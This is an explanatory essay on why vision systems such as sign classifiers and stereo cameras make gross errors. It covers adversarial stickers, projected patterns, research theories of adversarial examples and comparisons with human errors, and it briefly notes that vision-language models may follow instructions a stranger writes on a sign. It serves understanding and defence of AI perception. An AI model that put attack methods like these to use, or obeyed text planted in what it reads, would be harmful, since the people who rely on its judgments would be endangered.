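Simple arithmetic makes several safeguards look extremely reliable. If each of three fails once in 100 occasions, and the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million. But suppose that there is also some condition, such as thick dust, that defeats all three at once. If that condition occurs with probability $c$, and each of $n$ safeguards otherwise fails independently with probability $p$, then

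$$\Pr(\text{all fail})=c+(1-c)\,p^{n}$$

With $p=0.01$, $n=3$ and $c=0.001$, the answer is about one in 1,000, a thousand times worse than the first estimate. A fourth safeguard of the same kind would hardly change it. Improving the figure requires reducing $c$, by choosing safeguards that don't fail under the same conditions.

Stereo cameras are a good example of two devices that don't amount to two safeguards. Each camera sees an object in a slightly different position, and the software calculates the distance from the difference:

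$$Z=\frac{FB}{d}$$

$Z$ is the distance to the object, $B$ the spacing between the cameras, $F$ the focal length in pixels and $d$ the object's shift in pixels between the two pictures. With cameras 0.3 metres apart and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a shift of 15 pixels means the object is 20 metres away.

To measure the shift, the software has to find the same point in both pictures. Stripes make that hard because each one looks like its neighbours. If the stripes repeat every five pixels and the software matches one to the stripe beside it, it will measure a shift of 20 or 10 pixels instead of 15, and the object will seem to be 15 or 30 metres away. This can happen even when both cameras are working perfectly.

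The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes a test in which researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The perception system of the car behind judged part of the vehicle to be closer than it was, by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. A small patch in the right place could be enough to cause the error. The researchers, from the University of Florida and two Japanese universities, found this weakness in every kind of stereo system they tested, including several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. The announcement gives no success rates, so it shows that the error is possible but not how common it is.

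The stripes on a fence can have the same effect without an attacker, according to Sara Rampazzi, who leads the team. For conventional algorithms, her team wrote a software change that recognises repeated patterns and stops the system from choosing the wrong match. It also modified the AI models to respond differently to such patterns. An independent distance sensor, such as lidar, would provide another check. Lidar times its own light pulses instead of matching two pictures, so stripes do not give it a false match. A car that measures distance only with cameras lacks this check.

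## Why does an accurate network make such gross errors?

Maps and extra sensors can catch a network's mistakes, but they don't explain why it makes them despite labeling more than 90% of its test images correctly. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) notes that no explanation of adversarial examples is widely accepted. Researchers developed most of the competing explanations for tiny changes to digital images, so it takes some care to apply them to stickers and even more to apply them to snow.

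Szegedy and colleagues offered an early guess in 2013. The images that fool a network might be so rare that a random test never includes one, yet lie close to every ordinary image. Fractions are spread along the number line in a similar way. A number picked at random is almost certain not to be a fraction, yet there are fractions as close to it as you like. This would fit the facts, but it doesn't explain why training should produce such a strange pattern of errors.

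### Many small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a simpler cause in 2014. They started with a linear model, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results to get a score. Suppose that the model has 3,072 inputs, the brightness of 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, which is the size of image that the sticker team's networks used. Suppose also that every weight is either 0.05 or −0.05, and that an attacker may change each input by 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. The attacker raises every input with a positive weight and lowers every input with a negative one, so all the effects point the same way:

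$$3072\times0.05\times0.03\approx4.6$$

If the changes are equally large but their directions are random, most of the effects cancel. The typical total grows only with the square root of the number of inputs:

$$\sqrt{3072}\times0.05\times0.03\approx0.08$$

If the score is the natural logarithm of the odds between two labels, a shift of 4.6 changes the odds by a factor of 100. That would cut a model's probability for Stop from 90% to 8%, while the random change would move it by only about one point. The designed change shifts the score 55 times as far as the random one, even though it doesn't alter any pixel by a larger amount.

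Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks, though nonlinear, behave almost linearly because engineers choose nearly linear components to make training easier. They tested this with the single-step attack that Kurakin and colleagues later tried on printed photographs. The attack shifts every pixel by the same amount. With a step of a quarter of the brightness range, one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. A single straight step shouldn't work so often if the network's response curved sharply. When they moved an image further in the same direction, the wrong label persisted over a wide range, which counts against the idea that errors occur in tiny isolated pockets.

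The linear account also suggests a reason for transfer. Networks trained for the same task may learn similar weights, so a change that aligns with one network's weights will roughly align with another's. Goodfellow and colleagues altered digits to fool a deep network, then tested them on a simple linear classifier. When both models were wrong, they gave the same wrong label 84.6% of the time.

The arithmetic also suggests why computed stickers do more harm than random graffiti. Suppose stickers cover about a tenth of the sign's picture, or 300 inputs, and can change each input by 0.5. A computed pattern could shift the score by 7.5, while random speckles would typically shift it by about 0.4. This fits the finding by Bayzidi and colleagues that a few stickers in random places did little harm.

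Unlike random speckle, a plain black sticker darkens every pixel it covers. If the network's weights for those pixels mostly have the same sign, the effects add up, even though nobody designed the sticker to fool the network. Most graffiti would then be harmless, but a small fraction would be very harmful.

### Where a linear model misleads

Thomas Tanay and Lewis Griffin disputed the linear account in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016). Adding inputs increases the effect of a designed change, but it also increases the model's score on the unaltered image in proportion. Tanay and Griffin trained one linear classifier to tell 3s from 7s in images of 28 by 28 pixels and another on versions enlarged to 200 by 200, which have 51 times as many pixels. To make either classifier mislabel 99% of the digits, they had to change a typical pixel by about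 0.16. A large number of pixels therefore can't by itself explain why tiny changes work. The objection doesn't affect the comparison between designed and random changes, because that depends on cancellation and not on the size of the original score.

A linear classifier can have no adversarial examples at all. In one constructed case, every image has random noise in its left half, and its right half is either all black or all white. The classifier learns to ignore the left half, so an attacker can change the label only by shifting the right half past mid-grey, which anyone would notice.

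Tanay and Griffin's own explanation is that real images vary a great deal in some ways and hardly at all in others. Suppose a classifier uses two numbers. The first is 1 for stop signs and −1 for speed limits. The second measures a faint detail and stays between −0.01 and 0.01 in every photograph. If the classifier adds 20 times the second number to the first, it will still get every photograph right, because the faint detail never changes the score by more than 0.2. But an attacker who shifts the detail by 0.07 moves the score by 1.4 and can reverse any label. Ordinary test images can't expose this weakness because the detail varies too little in them. Tanay and Griffin call this boundary tilting, and showed that a stronger penalty against overfitting reduces it in linear classifiers.

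Another objection is that networks are less linear than Goodfellow and colleagues supposed. Many networks consist of a large number of linear pieces joined together. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the straight line from an image to its altered version crossed many pieces, more than a line in a random direction did. The paper treats this as a refutation of the linear account. That seems too strong, since a path can cross many joins without bending much if neighbouring pieces have similar slopes. But the finding does mean that a linear model only roughly approximates what a network does between one image and another.

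### Patterns that work but look like noise

Both accounts treat adversarial examples as a defect in the network. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues instead that many of them come from patterns that help to predict the label.

They define a feature $f$ as any number that can be computed from an image. With two possible labels, $y=1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after an attacker has made the worst permitted change:

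$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]\geq\rho>0,\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta\in S}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\geq\gamma>0$$

A useful feature that fails the second condition is called non-robust. Suppose some faint pattern averages 0.02 in stop signs and −0.02 in other signs, and an attacker can shift it by 0.03. The pattern helps distinguish stop signs in ordinary photographs, and a network that combines many such patterns will be more accurate. But the attacker can shift all of them to indicate the wrong label. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not penalize the use of non-robust features.

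To show that such features exist in real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object. They then altered every training photograph slightly so that the network gave it a wrong label of their choosing, and changed the photograph's label to match. To a person, the whole new training set seems mislabelled. For example, a picture that looks exactly like a cat might be labelled "deer". They trained a fresh network on this set and tested it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

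In one version they chose each wrong label at random, and the new network classified 63.3% of the ordinary photographs correctly. Guessing would get 10%, and a network trained normally got 95.3%. In the other version they labelled every cat "deer", every dog "frog", and so on by a fixed rule. This test is much harsher because a network that learned from the visible animals would classify every cat as a deer and get everything wrong. The new network still got 43.7% right. It must have learned what deer look like from the faint alterations that had made the first network classify images as deer.

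This also suggests why attacks transfer, since separate networks trained on similar photographs tend to pick up the same faint clues. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the images with the fixed rule. Attacks on the original network most often fooled the designs that had learned most from these images.

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, one of several replies published in the journal *Distill* in August 2019, Goh asked whether the alterations might have carried traces of ordinary, visible features. He trained a simple classifier that could use only features that small changes can't reverse. It scored 23.5% when the wrong labels were random, so visible features explain part of that result. It scored 6.8% when the wrong labels followed the fixed rule, which is worse than guessing, so visible features don't explain any of that more striking result.

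Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples by searching for changes that fooled one network while ten others still gave the right label. These changes fooled their target 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, whereas the usual attack fooled the new network 52.1% of the time. When he repeated the mislabelling experiment with these examples, the new network labelled only 2.5% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 23.7% with the usual attack. The examples exploited quirks of a single network and contained nothing useful for recognising ordinary photographs.

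He also trained a network to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones, with a tenth of the training labels deliberately wrong. A sensible classifier could withstand a change of 0.9 to every pixel, on a scale where black and white are two units apart. After one pass through the data the network was robust, but once it had trained long enough to memorise the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 was enough to change its classification of almost every test image. Overfitting must have caused the weakness, since the images can be classified robustly.

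In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accepted most of this. They explained that they had not meant their original paper to rule out bugs, only to show that fixing them won't be enough. They added that Nakkiran's examples don't transfer between networks, and that training on them doesn't teach a network to classify ordinary images, which is what they would expect if transfer depends on shared features.

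*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network trained on unaltered photographs with entirely wrong labels can also do well on the original test set. Engstrom and colleagues answered that the labels themselves can carry information. If an earlier network tends to label anything with a green background a frog, a network trained on those wrong labels learns to associate green with frogs, which is often correct.

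A later experiment is harder to reconcile with the claim that non-robust features are features of the world. For *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) prepared CIFAR-10 images that contained mainly robust or mainly non-robust features. They trained networks on these images using four methods, three of which use no labels (one has the network fill in missing patches). Networks trained on the robust images always reached at least 79% of the accuracy that the same method gave with natural images. With the non-robust images, the figure fell to 31% for the worst method. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts peculiar to one way of training. That weakens the claim about the world, but it doesn't solve the problem for sign classifiers trained on labelled images.

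### Elephant skin on a cat

Shortcuts can also be easy to see. Convolutional networks combine small local patterns into larger ones, and many researchers assumed that they therefore learn to recognise objects by shape. Geirhos and Michaelis (2018) tested this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, using images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. The best known has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a score of 63.9%, "indri", a kind of lemur, 26.4% and "black swan" 9.6%, which left almost nothing for any kind of cat. A close-up of elephant skin with no animal shape scored 81.4% for "Indian elephant".

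Relying on texture causes few errors on ordinary photographs, because things with elephant skin are nearly always elephants. The network learned a rule that works on the training images but fails when an image combines one object's shape with another's texture. Geirhos and Michaelis then trained the same network design on versions of the photographs redone in various artistic styles, so that texture no longer indicated what the object was. It learned to use shape instead, and they report that accuracy and robustness also improved.

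A network's design doesn't force it to rely on texture. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) traces much of this bias to a common way of preparing the training images. Training programs often crop photographs at random, and a small crop may show plenty of an animal's fur but not its complete outline. Networks trained on less tightly cropped images, with colour changes, blur and noise added, relied mostly on shape.

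It is less clear how far this applies to road signs, which have flat colours and little texture, but a network could learn other shortcuts from them. A hypothetical small classifier might tell stop signs from most other American signs by the amount of red in the picture. It would do well on clean signs but fail on a faded one, even without an attack, or on one with white and black rectangles over the red. The sticker experiment didn't establish which patterns its networks had learned.

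### Errors close to everything

The geometric account doesn't depend on what a network has learned. It starts from the fact that a classifier makes some errors, and asks how far a typical image is from the nearest one. If $E$ is the set of inputs that the classifier gets wrong, the average distance is

$$d(E)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{dist}(x,E)\big]$$

*Adversarial Spheres* (2018) works this out for data spread evenly over a sphere. If a classifier is wrong on 1% of the surface, its errors are as far as possible from everything else when they form a cap, such as one around the north pole. On Earth, that cap would begin at about 78 degrees north, and most places would be thousands of kilometres from it.

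A sphere in 3,072 dimensions is very different. A point's height above the equator is one of 3,072 coordinates whose squares must add up to 1, so it is typically only about $1/\sqrt{3072}$, or 0.018. Nearly the whole surface lies within about three degrees of the equator. To contain 1% of the surface, the cap has to begin just 2.4 degrees north, at a height of 0.042. The average distance to an error is then roughly

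$$d(E)\approx\frac{2.33}{\sqrt{3072}}\approx0.042$$

while two points picked at random are about 1.41 apart. Almost every point is within a few per cent of that distance from an error, and this is the best any classifier could do with an error rate of 1%. Greater accuracy barely helps. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% replaces 2.33 with 3.09, which puts the errors only a third further away. When the researchers trained three networks on artificial data of this kind, the networks' boundaries looked well behaved for the number of errors they made, so there was no need to suppose that they had any odd flaw.

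But real photographs aren't spread evenly over a sphere. Neighbouring pixels tend to match, edges continue, and most arrangements of 3,072 brightness values look like static. If photographs varied in only 50 independent ways, the same formula would put the average image 0.33 from an error, almost a quarter of the distance between two random images. A change that large would be visible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory of deep learning, makes a similar point about the structure of real data, and its answer to whether the geometry explains practical adversarial examples is "likely not by itself".

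The altered images may also lie outside the range of natural photographs, an explanation Wiyatno and colleagues mention in their review. A network has not been trained on such images, so its accuracy on real photographs does not limit its errors on them. But *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) objects that researchers have found adversarial examples within the natural range too. It proposes instead that the set of images a network accepts as, say, a stop sign extends in far too many dimensions, which gives an attacker many ways to alter an image so that it falls within the set.

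### Features that share the same units

The newest explanation concerns how a network stores what it has learned. Researchers often describe a feature inside a network as a direction in the space of its internal values. A layer with 512 values has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but ResNet-18, a common image network, has to tell 1,000 labels apart using a layer of that size. It can manage by letting the directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. The drawback is that activating one feature also activates others a little. The reading for feature $j$ is its own activation, $a_j$, plus interference from all the rest:

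$$\text{reading}_j=a_j+\sum_{i\neq j}a_i\,(v_i\cdot v_j)$$

Here $v_i\cdot v_j$ measures the overlap between two directions. Suppose 200 unrelated features each overlap with "speed limit" by 0.05. An ordinary photograph fully activates perhaps three of them, which adds 0.15 to the reading for "speed limit", too little to matter. An attacker who activates all 200 by 0.1 adds 1.0, as much as a real speed limit sign would. The arithmetic is the same as in the linear account, with features in place of pixels.

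Gorton and Lewis tested this in toy models that squeeze 100 features into 20 internal values. They controlled the amount of superposition by changing how often features occur together, since features that rarely coincide can share space more safely. The models became easier to attack as superposition increased, apart from one dip in vulnerability where pairs of features pointed in opposite directions. Training the models to resist attacks also reduced their superposition. In ResNet-18, a real network, they could test only this second effect. They compared copies trained to resist attacks of different strengths and measured superposition indirectly, because nobody can count a real network's features. The more robust copies appeared to have less superposition.

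In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) used a small artificial task to calculate the most damaging change to an input from the overlaps between features alone. They then ran a standard attack that did not use the theory. The two changes pointed in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 on a scale where unrelated changes score about 0 and identical ones score 1. Attacks transferred between models 5% of the time when the models' features were arranged differently and 98% when the arrangements matched. Image classifiers with a deliberately narrow layer also showed the predicted structure.

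Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is enough to create the weakness, but not that it causes every weakness. That limit seems right, because Nakkiran's black and white squares need hardly any features, and a classifier with 17 labels is under less pressure to squeeze features together than one with 1,000. Neither study tested road sign networks, and their strongest results come from models far simpler than those used in cars.

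### A label for every input

None of these accounts explains why a spoiled stop sign should turn into a speed limit instead of into nothing. A simpler cause is at work there. LISA-CNN had 17 labels and no way to decline, so once the evidence for Stop had weakened enough, some other sign had to win. A typical classifier computes a raw score $z_c$ for each label and converts the scores into confidences:

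$$p_c=\frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{k=1}^{17}e^{z_k}}$$

The network's confidence in a label depends only on the differences between scores. If all 17 scores are equal, each label gets 5.9%, however poorly they all fit the image. If one label leads each of the others by 4.6, the shift from the linear example, it gets 86%. A label that fits the image poorly can therefore still get high confidence if the others score much lower.

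Goodfellow and colleagues gave a digit classifier 10,000 images of random noise. It assigned a digit with a score above 0.5 to 98.35% of them, and its average confidence in those answers was 92.8%. When they replaced the forced choice with ten separate yes-or-no outputs, the rate fell, but only to 68%. Near-linear networks tend to give more extreme scores the further an input is from the training images, so a "none of these" option would help only if the network also learned when to use it. They trained one network to reject all the plain noise, but a single computed change to the noise could still make the network label it a digit with high confidence.

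A detector can report nothing, which may be why the attacks on Faster R-CNN so often made it miss the stop sign instead of mislabeling it. The forced choice of a label explains why the wrong label in 2017 was so odd, but not why the evidence for Stop weakened.

### Attacks and bad weather

Most of these explanations can be true together. Superposition and the linear account are nearly the same idea applied at different depths. Nakkiran's bugs and the features of Ilyas and colleagues both exist, and a standard attack probably uses some of each. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) also separates attacks that work through non-robust features from those that don't. Only the claims about a single main cause conflict. Goodfellow and colleagues called linearity the primary cause, while Gorton and Lewis take seriously the possibility that superposition is. The evidence for either is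 too narrow to decide between them, because an experiment can show that something produces adversarial examples without showing that it produces most of them.

The explanations differ more in how well they account for natural shift, and shortcuts account for it best. A network that relies on texture or surroundings will make mistakes whenever those change, whether or not the change is deliberate. This fits the elephant pasted into a living room, and perhaps the Austrian signs that a network trained on German ones could not read. Non-robust features also explain some of it. Engstrom and colleagues discuss a demonstration that networks can classify photographs from fine detail alone, and blur or heavy compression would destroy such detail. But one would expect blur to do less damage than an attack, because blur only removes the detail, whereas an attacker can turn it into evidence for the wrong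 label.

The linear, geometric and superposition accounts mainly concern the worst case. They explain why a search for errors succeeds where random noise fails. Weather involves no such search, but it isn't random noise either, because fog changes every pixel in a coordinated way and the effects needn't cancel. Still, if attacks and natural shift had a single shared cause, a network that resisted one should usually resist the other, and Taori and colleagues did not find that. A carmaker could remove every weakness to computed stickers and still have a car that misreads signs in the snow.

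## Would a person make the same mistakes?

Patterns computed to fool networks also affect people, but only slightly. The effect appears when people see a picture very briefly or have to choose between two answers that are equally wrong. On pictures that are hard for other reasons, people and networks mostly get different ones wrong.

### A sixteenth of a second

An attacker can't read the connections in a person's brain and calculate which pixels to change, so an attack on human vision has to rely on transfer. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, computed changes that fooled ten networks at once, because a pattern that fools many networks is more likely to fool another. They also added a first layer to each network that blurs the parts of a picture away from its centre, as the eye does.

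Thirty-eight people saw pictures of cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, or broccoli and cabbages. Each picture stayed on the screen for 63 or 71 milliseconds before a burst of noise replaced it, and the person pressed one of two buttons. The pattern used to alter pictures shifted colour values by up to 32 steps on a 0-to-255 scale, which is visible but generally not enough to mislead someone with time to look.

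Any visible pattern might make a picture harder to recognise, so the team also tested each pattern upside down, which kept the amount of noise the same but broke its alignment with the picture. The upright patterns fooled two networks 57% to 89% of the time, though the team hadn't used those networks to design the patterns. The inverted patterns changed the same networks' answers on fewer than 1.5% of pictures.

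People showed a weaker version of the same difference. Of the 35 who sorted cats and dogs, 29 were less accurate with the upright pattern than on clean pictures, and 22 were less accurate with it than with the inverted one. If orientation made no difference, about 17 or 18 people should have done worse with the upright pattern than with the inverted one. In another test, neither answer was right. For example, a person might see an aeroplane with a pattern computed for "dog" and have to choose between cat and dog. People chose the label the pattern was designed for more than half the time, which noise alone can't explain.

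Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, report an experiment with the same design and the same number of people in each group. They estimate that the upright pattern raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points compared with the inverted one. When they gave another group unlimited time to sort cats and dogs, people still missorted 13.5% of the pictures with the upright pattern and 8.9% of the controls. They accept that a pattern this large may hide some of the details that distinguish the two animals.

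### Guessing the machine's answer

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, gave people as much time as they wanted to guess how a network had labelled images. In their first experiment, people saw 48 abstract patterns that AlexNet had labelled as familiar objects, such as a bagel or a pinwheel. They chose between AlexNet's label and a random label from the other patterns, and picked AlexNet's 74% of the time. Zhou and Firestone ran eight such experiments, including one on the 3D objects that Athalye and colleagues had designed, and reported that between 81% and 98% of people matched the network's answers more often than chance would predict. They concluded that human intuition is a reliable guide to how machines will classify images.

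An above-chance score can be very low. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, point out that when people chose from 48 labels, matching the network on two pictures out of 48 was enough to count as agreement. About 45% of people who could not see the pictures would count as agreeing. None of the 335 people in the two experiments with 48 labels matched the network on even half of the pictures. Dujmović and colleagues recalculated the results as average agreement.

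| What people saw | Number of choices | Average agreement with the network | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns, network's label or a random one | 2 | 74.2% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns, all labels at once | 48 | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Patterns like television static | 8 | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits | 9 | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| 3D objects with altered surfaces | 2 | 59.6% | 50% |

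The results also depended on which wrong labels people could choose. One picture contained a fluorescent orange curve, which the network labelled a volcano. Among random labels, "volcano" may be the only one that suggests something orange and glowing. Dujmović and colleagues instead offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" as the alternatives. Across ten pictures, people agreed with the network 49.8% of the time when the alternatives were random and 28.5% when they fitted the picture. Guessing would give 25%. The researchers chose the fitting alternatives to be difficult, but these were also among the network's 1,000 labels, and it was still more than 99% confident in its answer.

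People can pick up some of what a network responds to, such as a colour or a curve, but usually not enough to lead them to the same label. Zhou and Firestone conjecture that if an attack is visible, robust and transferable, and fools a system with human-level accuracy, people will tend to see a resemblance between its images and the false label. The DiffSign posters are a possible counterexample, since they fooled two real cars but not most of the people surveyed. However, the conjecture is about resemblance, and nobody asked those people which sign the posters most resembled.

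### Which omelette looks more like a cat?

In their later experiments, Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit and used much smaller changes, from 2 to 16 steps. They showed people two nearly identical versions of a picture, such as an omelette, and asked which looked more like a cat. The versions differ only in their alterations, so a consistent preference has to come from those.

The experiment had three versions, with 389, 396 and 389 people. In the first, both pictures showed the object people were asked about, but one was altered to look more like it to networks and the other to look less like it. People might have preferred the sharper picture. The second version compared a pattern with its mirror image, which controls for the amount of noise but not for how visible the noise is against the picture. In the third, one version of the omelette was altered towards "cat" and the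 other towards another label, and people were asked about both labels. Their choices changed with the question, which a general preference for the clearer picture can't explain.

In all three versions, people tended to choose the picture that the networks would have chosen, even when the changes were only 2 steps. At that size, people did so on 52% of trials in the third version, compared with 85.3% for a network that the researchers hadn't used to compute the patterns. People would reach 52% if the pattern decided their answer on 4% of trials and they guessed on the rest. For the network, the pattern would have to decide about 71% of trials. The attack was black-box for both, so the network had no special disadvantage.

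### Do people and networks miss the same pictures?

Adversarial images are unusual, so it is also worth comparing mistakes on pictures that nobody designed to fool a network. Two observers with the same accuracy may get entirely different pictures wrong. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, measure this with error consistency, which is agreement on which items are missed beyond what accuracy alone predicts. If the observers have accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their mistakes are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on a share of pictures equal to

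$$c_{\text{exp}}=p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

Error consistency compares that with the observed share, $c_{\text{obs}}$:

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Suppose a person and a network each read 100 signs and each get 90 right. By chance they should both be right on 81 and both wrong on one, so $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.82. If six of their mistakes are on the same signs, they are both right on 86 and both wrong on six, so $c_{\text{obs}}$ is 0.92 and

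$$\kappa=\frac{0.92-0.82}{1-0.82}\approx0.56$$

One shared mistake would give a $\kappa$ of 0, and ten would give 1.

Geirhos and colleagues used pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture, like the cat with elephant skin. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories. The average $\kappa$ was 0.331 between two people, but 0.068 between ResNet-50 and people. For AlexNet, a much older and less accurate network, the average with people was 0.080. CORnet-S, which its designers modelled on the primate visual system, had no higher $\kappa$ with people than ResNet-50 did, but the two networks had a $\kappa$ of 0.711 with each other.

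Part of the gap between people and networks comes from the measure, $\kappa$. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) attributes some of the gap to large differences in accuracy. If a person gets 90% right and a network 50%, $\kappa$ can't exceed 0.2, even if the network misses every picture the person misses. In a test with black silhouettes, people averaged 75% and networks 54%, which limits $\kappa$ to about 0.56.

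Newer comparisons show some progress toward human-like errors. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) grouped distorted pictures by how much the distortion reduced human accuracy, and excluded those so distorted that people were guessing. It divided each model's agreement with people by people's agreement with each other. Vision-language models had the most human-like errors overall. Vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, were often more accurate than convolutional networks, but their errors were less human-like when the distortion was mild. On heavily blurred or noisy pictures, convolutional networks' error consistency with people was close to zero.

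No model came close to the agreement between people. But Xu and colleagues tested CLIP and other older models, so their results don't show how the leading systems of 2026 would do. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) compares people's descriptions of scenes with those from a decade of models. It finds that multimodal language models, the most recent kind it covers, can still rely on different parts of an image than people do.

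### Did the network ever know what a stop sign is?

One response to the 2017 experiment is that the network never had the concept of a stop sign. On this view, anyone with the concept can recognise a stop sign with a few stickers on it. The network can't, so it must have learned something else that correlates with stop signs in photographs.

The argument's weak premise is that having a concept rules out gross errors. Someone who mistakes a spider for a snake in a sixteenth of a second still knows what both animals are. A defender of the argument could reply that the person would correct the mistake on a second look, while the network would give the same answer to the same picture every time. But whether LISA-CNN had the concept of a stop sign also depends on what having it involves. If it includes knowing that drivers must stop, LISA-CNN lacked it even without the stickers, because it had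 only learned to attach 17 labels to small pictures. If it only means sorting pictures correctly, LISA-CNN had it to some degree, and the stickers show where that ability failed.

Chaz Firestone, in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), objects to inferring what a system knows from what it does under unequal conditions. Veerabadran and colleagues cite his distinction between performance and competence when they suggest that differences between people and networks may come from limits on showing what they know, not from what they know. Zhou and Firestone give examples of unequal conditions, such as a network receiving exact pixel values while a person's eyes may be unable to detect a faint pattern. A person can also say that a cloud looks like a dog without thinking that it is one, but a classifier has to pick a label.

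This is a good reason to distrust quick comparisons, but a weaker reason to think that people and networks see alike, because that also requires the differences to shrink when conditions are more equal. Dujmović and colleagues gave people the same kind of forced choice, and their agreement with the networks fell almost to the level of guessing once the alternatives were plausible. They add that changing an object's colour or pose can fool a network even though people see the change clearly. Drivers can also see the stickers on the stop sign, and better eyesight wouldn't make them read the sign as a speed limit of 45.

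The philosopher Cameron Buckner questions whether these responses are simply mistakes. In *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (2020), he starts from the finding that networks can use patterns that predict labels but mean nothing to people. Scientists usually take successful prediction as evidence that they have found something real, so some of these patterns may be real regularities that people have never noticed. Others may be artefacts of the network's processing, like a lens flare in a photograph. Someone who knows how flares arise can use one to learn about the light and the lens, even though it isn't an object in the scene.

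Patterns that help a network predict correctly may not reflect regularities in the world. Li and colleagues found that such patterns were much less useful to networks trained by other methods, which makes it more likely that they are artefacts. Even a real regularity would be a poor guide to road signs. A hidden pattern in a medical scan might reveal a disease that no doctor can see, but road signs mean what people have agreed they mean, so a network that detects a speed limit no driver can see is wrong.

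### The next driver

People also miss stop signs hidden behind hedges and mistake a 30 for an 80 in heavy rain. These errors are familiar, so a road authority can often guess the cause and fix it, for example by cutting the hedge. A driver who misses a stop sign may also notice the crossing traffic, or hear a passenger shout, and brake.

The next driver may not make the same mistake. If two observers each miss 10% of signs, the chance that the second misses a sign that the first has missed is

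$$0.1+0.9\,\kappa$$

If two drivers each miss 10% of signs, the probability that the second misses a sign the first missed depends on $\kappa$, which measures how much their errors overlap beyond chance. Geirhos and colleagues found a $\kappa$ of 0.331 between people, which makes this probability about 40%. They found 0.711 between the networks CORnet-S and ResNet-50, which makes it 74% at the same error rate. Two copies of one network that receive the same picture have a $\kappa$ of 1, so the second copy always misses a sign the first missed.

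The first two figures are only illustrations, because they come from odd pictures of objects, not signs. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* also finds much less agreement between networks on another dataset, with an average $\kappa$ of 0.23, about the same as the 0.22 between two monkeys. Cars from different makers may therefore catch many of each other's mistakes. Cars with the same software are less likely to do so, but they pass a sign at different times and in different light, so one may read a sign that another missed. This probably happens less often if the sign carries stickers computed for many views.

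## Do models that combine vision and language make fewer gross errors?

Models that combine vision and language resist some attacks that fool older sign classifiers, but they also make new kinds of error. What they have learned from text can outweigh what a picture shows, and they may follow instructions that a stranger has written on a sign.

A vision-language model takes images and text together and usually answers in text. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, sum up the common design in one equation:

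$$y=f_l\big(f_v(I),\,f_t(p)\big)$$

Here $I$ is an image and $p$ is the prompt, the written question or instruction that goes with it. The tokenizer, $f_t$, splits the prompt into words and parts of words, called tokens, and turns each into a list of numbers. The vision encoder, $f_v$, turns the image into lists of numbers of the same kind. The language model, $f_l$, takes in both sets of lists and scores every token that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the answer and repeats until the answer is complete.

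Many vision encoders divide an image into small square patches. An image of 336 by 336 pixels contains 576 patches of 14 by 14 pixels, so the language model might receive 576 units from the picture and 30 from the question. A distant stop sign 28 pixels wide would fill only about four patches.

LISA-CNN could output only one of 17 labels, but a vision-language model can describe a stop sign with stickers on it as exactly that. It can also connect the picture with facts from its training text, such as what drivers must do at a stop sign.

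### A burning car in the road

Developers hope that this knowledge will help with scenes that rarely appear in driving data. In October 2024, Waymo (2024) introduced EMMA, a research model that it built on Google's Gemini to use Gemini's broad knowledge of the world. According to Vanhoucke's slides, *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, EMMA receives camera images and text that gives both a route command, such as "turn left", and the car's recent motion. It outputs a series of points for the car to drive through.

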